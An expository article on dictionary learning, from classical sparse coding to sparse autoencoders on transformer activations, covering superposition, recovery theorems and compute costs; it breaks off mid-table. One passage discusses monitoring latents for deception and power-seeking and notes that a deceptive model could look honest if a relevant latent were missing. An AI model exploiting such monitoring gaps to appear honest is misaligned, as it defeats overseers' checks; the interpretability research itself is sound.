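# Scaling dictionary learning from classical sparse coding to transformer language models

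## Activations, features and superposition in a transformer

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a long list of directions from a large collection of vectors and write each vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed the approach in the 1990s for images and other signals. Since about 2021, researchers have applied it to the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. They hope the learned directions will match things the model represents, such as the language of a passage or a bug in code. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

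### The vectors inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers that change its values but not its length. The model then uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 numbers as a typical vector length.

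Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what an earlier noun referred to. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer like this, omitting a rescaling step:

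h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. Each part only adds to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier parts have added.

In its original form, the MLP computes W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's are matrices of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. Each row of W₁ produces one weighted sum of the entries of h. ReLU keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the MLP's neurons. The MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and W₂ converts them back into a vector of the original length.

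An activation is the vector at one place in the transformer for one token, such as the residual stream after the twelfth layer or the values of all the neurons in the third MLP. A million tokens of text yield a million activations at each place, and these activations are the data for dictionary learning.

### Why single neurons looked hard to read

A natural first step is to interpret the neurons one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so knowing that it fired reveals very little about the input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For several years they appeared to be the norm in language models, though some work from 2025 and 2026 finds MLP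 neurons easier to interpret than that suggested.

There is no reason to start with single entries in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, which would change the entries without changing the model's outputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe such a space as lacking a privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but often they still don't align.

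### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

Dictionary learning rests on two hypotheses about what the model does instead. Both concern features, meaning properties of the input or of the computation that the model itself represents. Features are hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude anything a model has discovered and people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

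The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

The d's are directions of length one and the c's are amounts. The oldest evidence for the hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". More recent support comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained with labels to read a known concept from activations, and from steering, in which adding a direction to a running model's activations changes its behaviour in the expected way. As counterexamples, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point to quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions at once. Barez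 and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right.

The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that m, the number of features, is much larger than n, the number of dimensions. An n-dimensional space can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network that uses them can represent far more features, but when one feature is present, readings of the others are slightly wrong. This error, called interference, does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them are then present together.

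Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

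That demonstration uses a toy model, and polysemantic neurons in a real model do not by themselves show superposition. Shi and colleagues give the simplest reason. If two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere. Bricken and colleagues give another reason, using an example in which a single neuron can only be on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although no features overlap as directions. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

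### Three features in a plane

A small example makes interference concrete. Take three directions of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues saw triangles like this, among other shapes, in their trained networks. The obvious way to measure how much of d₁ an activation contains is to take its dot product with d₁. If only d₁ is present, with amount 1, the dot product is correctly 1. If only d₂ is present, also with amount 1, the dot product is −1/2 even though d₁ is absent, and this error is called interference.

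When only one feature is present, in a positive amount, a ReLU removes the false readings for the other two. For d₂ alone, the three readings are −1/2, 1 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets both negative readings to zero. The ReLU is less reliable when two features are present. Suppose the activation contains d₂ in the amount 1 and d₁ in the amount 0.2. The reading for d₁ is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero, as if d₁ were absent.

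No measuring direction better than d₁ can avoid this interference, because the three directions sum to zero. Any vector b whose dot product with d₁ is 1 must have dot products with d₂ and d₃ that add up to −1, so changing b only moves the interference from one feature to the other. The amounts can still be recovered exactly if they are never negative and at most two features are present. The method is to multiply each of the three readings by 2/3, then subtract the smallest result from all three. In the case just described, the readings are −0.3, 0.9 and −0.6, and the method returns the correct amounts, 0.2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the smallest result is a nonlinear step that compares the features with one another.

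If all three features are present in equal amounts, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart. Recovery therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once.

### Linearly represented is weaker than linearly readable

The triangle's features are linearly represented, because the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, but they are not linearly readable, because no fixed set of dot products returns the right amounts. People often confuse these two properties. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how much they differ in general. They asked how many dimensions n a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are present at once.

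If any decoding method is allowed, classical results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, give a width of order k log(m/k). The decoder searches for the code (the list of amounts) with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the activation. Garg and colleagues prove that if each feature must be readable by a single dot product, with an error below some ε on every permitted input, a width of order k² log m is enough and one of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

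The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all k features present has the same sign. Random directions in n dimensions overlap by about 1/√n, so the error in a reading is then about k/√n, and keeping it below ε takes n of order k²/ε². The lower bound still holds if the measuring directions are chosen separately from the feature directions. It also holds if each reading has an offset and a ReLU, at least where features are simply present or absent, because a plain threshold on a dot product can separate the inputs with a feature from those without it whenever a ReLU of that dot product can.

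Barin-Pacela and colleagues put numbers to this. Take a million features with 100 present at once, and set the unknown constants in both bounds to one:

| Way of reading | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k ln(m/k) | about 920 |
| Linear | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | about 20,000 |

A typical width of 4,096 lies between the two, so by this estimate a model could hold a million features that a good nonlinear method would recover but linear probes together could not.

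These figures are a fairly loose illustration. The proof of the lower bound requires an error tolerance above k^(3/2)·√5/√m, which is about 2.2 for these values, while the amounts never exceed 1. The bound also makes the severe demand that reading succeed on every possible combination of features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) relaxes that demand. For randomly drawn directions and any one combination fixed in advance, interference partly cancels, and a width of order k log m lets linear reading succeed with high probability. With the constant set to one, that is about 1,400 dimensions, well below 4,096. But the theorem's actual constants give roughly 15,000 for an error of at most 1/2, no noise and a 1% chance of failure. The constants therefore matter as much as the formulas here, and nobody knows m or k for a real model. Still,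 as more features are present together, the width needed for guaranteed linear reading grows much faster than the width needed for nonlinear recovery.

A poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a model does not represent something. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features, each either present or absent, that share one dimension and point in opposite directions along it. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either.

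### Latents, and what a decomposition is for

Dictionary learning estimates feature directions from activations alone. The learned set of directions is called the dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions. For language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to turn each activation into a sparse code and then rebuild the activation from that code and the dictionary.

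A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, with its atom and its coefficient. Bricken and colleagues call these units "features", as do Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes SAEs trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. This usage is common, but it assumes that each latent corresponds to a feature of the model, which has to be tested by experiment. The model has its features whether or not anyone has looked for them, whereas latents depend on the SAE, and a different SAE trained on the same activations may have different ones.

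Researchers want such a decomposition because they can study its parts one at a time, whereas the space of possible activations is far too large to explore point by point. They can identify what a model represents by looking at the inputs on which each latent is active. They can trace a computation by working out how much each latent contributes to a layer's output and to the latents of later layers. They can also check a model for unwanted behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code, and researchers could monitor these latents while a model runs, or edit them.

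These uses have different requirements. For naming what a model represents, it may be enough that a latent's label fits the text on which the latent is active. Tracing a computation requires latents that correspond to quantities the model computes with. Checking for deception requires a dictionary that includes every relevant latent, because a deceptive model could look honest if the relevant latent were missing, and Templeton and colleagues say their dictionary is incomplete. Finding the latent would not show that the model is deceptive either, since, as they point out, a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

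## Sparse coding before language models

Researchers developed dictionary learning on data much smaller than a transformer's activations, mostly patches of photographs a few pixels wide. Write x for a data vector with n entries, D for a matrix whose m columns are the atoms, and z for a code with one coefficient per atom, so that Dz is a weighted sum of atoms. For N data vectors, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, state the problem in what became the standard form:

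minimise Σᵢ ( ½‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ) over D and z₁, …, z_N, with ‖dⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every atom dⱼ

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the coefficients (the sum of their absolute values), multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. The length of the atoms is limited because otherwise one could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

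The L1 norm is used as a substitute for L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, which is what one actually wants to keep small. A larger λ generally gives sparser codes, but no formula converts λ into L0, so people find a suitable λ by trial and error. The problem is non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Because it becomes convex when either the dictionary or the codes are held fixed, most methods alternate between updating one and updating the other.

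### What sparse coding found in photographs

A neuroscience experiment made the approach well known. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges and bars at a particular position, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field asked whether a preference for sparse codes is enough to explain this in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and trained a randomly initialized dictionary of 192 atoms on them.

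Their cost function was the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and all gave similar results. For each patch, the algorithm adjusted the coefficients until the cost stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it moved each atom a small step towards the remaining errors, weighting each error by that atom's coefficient. The atoms settled after about 400,000 patches.

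Nearly all the learned atoms were small oriented edges, each confined to one part of the patch and to one range of scales. On the same kind of data, principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly resemble no known cell. The atoms matched real cells well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for real cells, and responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales.

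Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components. It recovered the components, even when they overlapped and so were not perpendicular. The researchers could therefore check their results against the known components for the artificial images and against recordings from real cells for the photographs. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check results against.

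The dictionary for photographs had fewer atoms than a patch has pixels, so it was not overcomplete in the usual sense, although the algorithm allows overcomplete dictionaries. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then studied dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

### Finding the codes

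Once the dictionary D is fixed, the separate task for each data vector x is to find a sparse z such that Dz is close to x. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, note that finding the best z is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Trying every combination is impractical even at modest sizes, since there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 10 atoms from 256.

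Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, proposed a greedy shortcut. Matching pursuit starts with every coefficient at zero and a residual r equal to x, and then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the dot product of r with every atom.
2. Take the atom whose dot product is largest in absolute value, and add that dot product to the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the same multiple of the atom from r.

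If the atoms have length one, the new residual is perpendicular to the atom just used, and its squared length falls by the square of the dot product. The algorithm stops when the residual is small enough or the code uses a set number of atoms.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section make a good test. Let x = d₁ + d₂, and allow only non-negative coefficients, so that an atom qualifies only if its dot product with the residual is positive. At the start d₁ and d₂ tie at 1/2, and the algorithm can begin with d₁:

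| Step | Atom used | Dot product | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | d₂ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | d₁ | 3/8 | 7/8 | 3/4 | 3/64 |
| 4 | d₂ | 3/16 | 7/8 | 15/16 | 3/256 |

The updated coefficients run 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and approach the correct values of 1 and 1 without reaching them. Because the two atoms overlap, each correction to one atom's coefficient leaves a new error along the other atom. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993) fixed this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far after each new choice. In the example, it would return exactly 1 and 1 after two steps.

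The three directions sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. If negative coefficients are allowed, matching pursuit selects d₃ first, gives it the coefficient −1, and stops with zero error. This code uses one atom where the non-negative code uses two, and the two codes share no atoms. The vector alone therefore doesn't determine whether d₁ and d₂ are "present" or a negative amount of d₃ is, because that depends on the sign convention.

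Negative coefficients make sense for image patches, because an edge with its sign reversed is the same edge with light and dark swapped. It is much less clear what a negative amount of "this text is in French" would mean, and sparse autoencoders usually keep their codes non-negative. The classical literature also had non-negative methods. Mairal and colleagues describe one, and *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design* presents another.

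A greedy method selects atoms one at a time. In *Basis pursuit* (1994), Chen and Donoho proposed considering all atoms together and choosing, among the codes that reproduce x exactly, the one with the smallest L1 norm. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. When the data are noisy, researchers usually allow some reconstruction error and minimise the standard objective above with D fixed, a problem statisticians call the Lasso.

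The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because of the conditions that hold at the minimum. The dot product between an atom and the remaining error has absolute value λ if the atom's coefficient is non-zero, and at most λ otherwise. A coefficient therefore stays at zero unless its atom's dot product with the error would otherwise exceed λ in absolute value. Because some error remains along every atom in use, L1 coefficients tend to be too small, a bias that later methods for language models are meant to remove.

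Iterative thresholding is a simple way to reach this minimum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues credit the basic algorithm, ISTA, to Daubechies and colleagues (2004) and its faster version, FISTA, to Beck and Teboulle (2009). ISTA starts from z = 0 and repeats one update:

z ← S( z + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dz) )

The vector Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the dot product of each atom with the remaining error, so the update raises the coefficients of atoms that point along the error. Dividing by L, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, keeps the steps small enough to converge. The function S then moves every entry towards zero by λ/L, stopping at zero. If codes must be non-negative, S also sets negative entries to zero, which makes it a ReLU with an offset. A single update from z = 0 then has the same form as one layer of a neural network.

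In the triangle, L is 3/2. For x = d₁ + d₂, with λ = 0.1 and non-negative codes, the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ are both 0.267 after one update, 0.444 after two and 0.563 after three, while the coefficient of d₃ stays at zero. The first two converge to 0.8 rather than the true value of 1 because the penalty shrinks them.

FISTA applies ISTA's update at a point slightly beyond the current code, zₜ + βₜ(zₜ − zₜ₋₁), where βₜ rises towards 1 with each step. This momentum reduces the worst-case gap between the objective and its minimum after t steps from order 1/t to order 1/t². Both methods still need many updates for every data vector, and must repeat them each time the dictionary changes.

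### Learning the dictionary

When the codes are fixed, finding the best dictionary is a least-squares problem. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) learns a dictionary by generalising K-means clustering, which represents each data vector by the nearest of K centres. K-means is an extreme kind of sparse coding, with one atom per vector and a coefficient fixed at one. It alternates between assigning vectors to centres and moving the centres, and K-SVD likewise alternates between computing codes, by any pursuit method, and improving the atoms.

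K-SVD updates one atom at a time. To update dⱼ, it takes the data vectors whose codes use dⱼ and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction and the coefficients, one per vector, that best fit the residuals. These become the new atom and its coefficients. Vectors that did not use dⱼ are left out, so the codes stay as sparse as before. Earlier methods kept the coefficients fixed while changing the atoms, but Aharon and colleagues found that changing both together speeds up convergence.

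K-SVD goes through the whole training set at every iteration, which becomes slow with millions of vectors. Mairal and colleagues designed an online algorithm that takes a small batch at a time. It computes codes for the batch with the current dictionary and adds the results to two running totals:

A = Σ zzᵀ and B = Σ xzᵀ

These totals contain everything the dictionary update needs from past data, so the algorithm can discard the vectors. It then replaces each atom dⱼ with dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ, where aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B, and shortens the result to length one if it is longer.

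Mairal and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this process converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the dictionary lowers the objective to first order. They could not guarantee that it finds the best dictionary overall, and they point out that no other method could either. In their experiments, runs from different random starts reached almost the same objective value. This is reassuring about the optimisation, but dictionaries with different atoms can have the same objective value.

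They trained on a million image patches in three settings:

| Patches | Entries per vector | Atoms | Non-zero coefficients per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, black and white | 64 | 256 | about 10 |
| 12 × 12, colour | 432 | 512 | about 40 |
| 16 × 16, black and white | 256 | 1,024 | about 40 |

These sizes were typical of image processing at the time, with at most four atoms per dimension. The online algorithm beat its batch version in every setting. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the dictionary slightly after each batch, did about as well once Mairal and colleagues had carefully tuned its step size. This matters for larger dictionaries because gradient descent does not require the total A, which has m² entries, about a million for 1,024 atoms but 10¹² for a million atoms.

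Mairal and colleagues remark that every dictionary learning method sometimes produces atoms that the codes never or hardly ever include. The usual remedy was to replace such an atom with a randomly chosen training vector. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and their unused atoms are called dead latents.

### When a known dictionary determines the code

A vector has infinitely many codes in an overcomplete dictionary, and mathematicians have found several conditions under which the sparsest code is unique.

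The most exact one uses the spark of D, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Suppose two codes, each with at most k non-zero coefficients, give the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero coefficients, and D maps it to zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same. In the triangle, any two directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for k = 1. It fails for k = 2, as the two codes for d₁ + d₂ show. Requiring non-negative codes restored uniqueness there, but the spark condition does not depend on the signs of the coefficients.

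Spark is hard to use in practice. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that deciding whether a matrix meets the condition is itself NP-hard. Coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms of length one. A classical theorem says that if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then a code with k non-zero coefficients is the sparsest one for its vector, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find it.

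This bound is convenient but very cautious. Among a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0156, so even the best possible arrangement has a guarantee only up to k = 32. For randomly drawn directions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, and the guarantee ends at about k = 5.

The restricted isometry property gives better numbers. A dictionary has this property at order s if, for some δ below 1,

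(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero coefficients. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. At order 2k this rules out two different k-sparse codes for one vector, by the same argument about their difference. If δ is small enough, basis pursuit also finds the right code, and a little noise causes only a little error. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once n is of order k log(m/k), which is where the favourable width for nonlinear recovery in the previous section comes from. A learned dictionary is not random, however, and so the result does not automatically cover it.

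### When the data determine the dictionary

For language models, both the dictionary and the coefficients are unknown. Reordering the atoms, or rescaling an atom, gives the same reconstruction if the coefficients are adjusted to match, so one can at best recover the dictionary up to order and scale.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that it is possible in principle to recover a dictionary uniquely from sparse data. Suppose the true dictionary meets the spark condition, every code has at most k non-zero coefficients, and the data include enough vectors for every combination of k atoms. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with k-sparse codes must be the true one, up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found it.

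The reasoning is simplest for k = 1, where each data vector is a multiple of a single atom, so any rival dictionary must also contain a multiple of that atom. For larger k, vectors built from the same k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace. Given enough of these vectors, some must also share a set of k atoms in the rival dictionary, so those atoms span the same subspace. Individual atoms lie where such subspaces intersect. For k = 2, for example, two different planes that both contain d₁ intersect in the line along d₁.

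Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that closely resembles superposition. 16 × 16 image patches were compressed to half as many numbers with a random matrix, and sparse coding was run on the result. The atoms learned from the compressed data looked like noise, but correlating each coefficient with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented edges, so the compression had preserved the codes. Researchers use a similar method when they interpret a latent from the text on which it is active.

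The theorem requires an enormous amount of data. With randomly drawn coefficients, k + 1 vectors for each combination of k atoms are enough, but for 256 atoms and k = 10 that comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ vectors. Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data need not cover every combination. Roughly, it is enough that the combinations containing a given atom have no other atom in common, which is possible with only as many combinations as there are atoms. They also allow for noise, with errors in the recovered atoms proportional to it. Their proof still requires far more vectors than any real dataset contains.

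These uniqueness theorems don't show how to find a solution. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) prove that the L1 objective minimised in practice has, with high probability, a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with some noise and a limited share of outliers (vectors unrelated to the dictionary). An algorithm that starts near the true dictionary can therefore stay near it, but the result doesn't guarantee that one starting from random values will get there. Gribonval and colleagues list other methods that do have such a guarantee, under different assumptions, but note that nobody had yet tried them on practical problems.

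Their estimate of the data required is also lower, on the order of nm³ vectors. If the unknown constant is one, that is about a billion vectors for n = 64 dimensions and m = 256 atoms, a thousand times what Mairal and colleagues used for a dictionary of that size. That dictionary was still useful, so the bounds are probably pessimistic.

### Premises that activations may not meet

These conditions are sufficient, so dictionary learning may still work on a dataset that violates them, but without the guarantee. There are several reasons for doubt about activations, and later experiments on trained models are needed to tell how serious each one is.

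The theorems assume that the researcher knows how sparse the codes are and how many atoms there are, or at least has a good upper limit. For a language model, nobody knows the right number of atoms. Some limit on the number is unavoidable, because a dictionary with one atom per data vector would reproduce everything perfectly with k = 1. Garfinkle and Hillar calculate how the guarantee weakens when the limit is too high. Suppose there are 1,000 true atoms and each appears in 10 of the combinations that the data cover. If the learned dictionary has 1,050 atoms, their theorem guarantees the recovery of only 550 of the true ones, and with about 110 extra atoms it guarantees almost none.

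Low coherence is doubtful too. Gribonval and colleagues require that the overlaps between any atom and any k others add up to at most 1/4. Features with related meanings, such as two kinds of legal document, could easily overlap more than that. Even image dictionaries fit this requirement poorly. Mairal and colleagues found that learned atoms were in general so highly correlated that simple thresholding methods became slow, and they switched to another solver. The requirement that m be no larger than about n² matters less, because 4,096 dimensions would allow about 17 million atoms, and Gribonval and colleagues suspect that this limit comes from their method of proof.

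They also assume that each vector's active atoms are a uniformly random set and that the signs of any two active coefficients are equally likely to agree or disagree. Language violates the first assumption because its properties occur in clusters, and some may almost never occur apart. Non-negative codes violate the second because their nonzero coefficients are all positive.

Co-occurrence of this kind can change which atoms sparse coding learns. If two perpendicular unit-length atoms always appear together, each with a coefficient of 1, coding them separately gives an L1 norm of 2. A single unit-length atom pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vectors with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, so merging them lowers the L1 penalty. No other objective could recover the two atoms from these data alone, because a model with only one feature there would produce identical vectors.

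The equation x = Dz gives every feature a single direction. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as an angle on a circle, which lies in a plane. A dictionary could cover that plane with two atoms, usually using both with coefficients of either sign, or with seven atoms, using one for each day. The seven-atom version gives sparser codes but takes up more of the dictionary. The learned atoms would then depend on m and λ as well as on the model, and no single atom would represent the whole feature.

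## From a search for every input to a trained encoder

Researchers first applied sparse coding to language through word vectors, which represent each word with one fixed vector. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used an L1 penalty to recode four sets of word vectors, in the largest case turning 300 entries per word into 3,000 coefficients. To test whether people could make sense of single coefficients, they showed judges four words with high values of one coefficient and a fifth with a low value, and asked them to pick out the fifth. Judges succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse codes, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The codes with 3,000 coefficients were only modestly sparse. About 91% of the coefficients were zero, which left some 270 nonzero coefficients per word,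 almost as many as the 300 entries in the original vectors.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used K-SVD to learn about 2,000 atoms from 300-dimensional word vectors, allowing at most five atoms per word. For the word "tie", the method returned atoms for clothing, league seasons, drawn matches and cables, plus one for opera singing that looks like a mistake. Their theory predicts that an ambiguous word's vector is roughly the average of the vectors its senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To check this, they replaced random pairs of words with single invented words and retrained the vectors. When they merged only ten pairs, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted averages. Most coefficients were positive, although the method did not require it, which lends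 some support to non-negative codes for language.

### Searching for codes inside a transformer

A word-embedding table stores one vector per word, but a transformer computes new vectors, called activations, each time the word appears, and these depend on the context. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied classical dictionary learning to these activations. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer whose activations have 768 entries, and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. For each batch of 200 activations, they ran 1,000 FISTA steps to find non-negative codes and then updated the dictionary once.

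One of the atoms responded to "left" as a verb. At the bottom of the network, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of the word. By layer 4, that one coefficient separated the two about as well as a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another atom responded to converted measurements such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples at layer 6 were converted measurements, but 64.5% were at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Yun and colleagues selected these atoms as illustrations and looked mainly at their strongest activations, so the results show that interpretable atoms exist but not how common they are. It is also unclear whether the dictionary was overcomplete. Yun and colleagues write that there are typically more atoms than dimensions, while Bricken and colleagues describe the dictionary as undercomplete.

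Training took about two days on one graphics processor, with 200,000 updates that required 40 million searches for a code. At the same rate, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used two years later would have taken about 400 days.

### What a search costs with a million atoms

The amount of computation also grows with the size of the dictionary. The smallest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained has 1,048,576 atoms. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a matrix with one column per atom has 4.3 billion entries. Multiplying an activation by this matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per matrix entry, or about 8.6 billion operations. A trained encoder does this once. An ISTA iteration does it twice, first to compute the reconstruction Dz and then to compare the remaining error with every atom, so 100 iterations take about 1.7 trillion operations.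 Matching pursuit needs one such multiplication for each atom it adds.

The table gives the totals for 8 billion activations, with times for a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

| Way of finding codes | Operations per activation | Operations for 8 billion | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder pass | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days |
| Matching pursuit, 100 atoms | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 200 days |
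| ISTA, 100 iterations | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10²² | 400 days |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving in training. An autoencoder must also run its decoder and compute gradients, so a training step takes about as much compute as five encoder passes. With ordinary dense arithmetic, ISTA then needs about 40 times as much compute as the autoencoder, rather than 200 times. A large company could train one dictionary this way, but could hardly do the dozens of trial runs that people use to choose λ and the number of atoms.

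The full factor of 200 applies again after training, when someone reads a model's activations while it runs. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token. An encoder pass at one layer adds roughly half that number, while 100 ISTA iterations add more than 100 times the model's own operations.

### Training a network to predict the code

Well before anyone studied language models this way, researchers in computer vision had found sparse coding too slow for real-time use. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, proposed training a network to predict the codes. Their starting point was the ISTA update, which one can rearrange as

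z ← S(Bx + Gz), with B = Dᵀ/L and G = I − DᵀD/L

where I is the identity matrix and S is the step that shrinks each coefficient towards zero. Each update is therefore a layer of a neural network, and B and G are the same for every input. Gregor and LeCun fixed a small number of updates and treated B, G and the amounts of shrinkage as weights to learn. They trained the network, called LISTA (learned ISTA), to match the codes that a full search had found. A similar network based on another search algorithm, coordinate descent, needed about a tenth of that algorithm's computation to reach the same error.

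This approach is an example of amortised inference, in which one trained function predicts the codes for all inputs. Training the function takes compute, but that compute is spread over every input that follows.

LISTA would not scale to a dictionary with a million atoms, because G has an entry for every pair of atoms, about 10¹² in all. But G has no effect on the first update, when z is still zero. A network that stops after that update needs only B and the shrinkage step, and is essentially the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Without G, however, a large coefficient on one atom cannot lower the coefficients of atoms that overlap with it.

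### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an SAE turns an activation x into a code z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = Dz + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the offsets b_d and b_e to minimise the average over all activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with every column of D held at length one. For n-dimensional activations and m latents, W has m rows and D has m columns. Latent j consists of row j of W and its offset, which determine when it is active, and column j of D, which is its atom. Each part has a classical counterpart:

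| Part of the SAE | Counterpart in sparse coding |
|---|---|
| Decoder matrix D | The dictionary |
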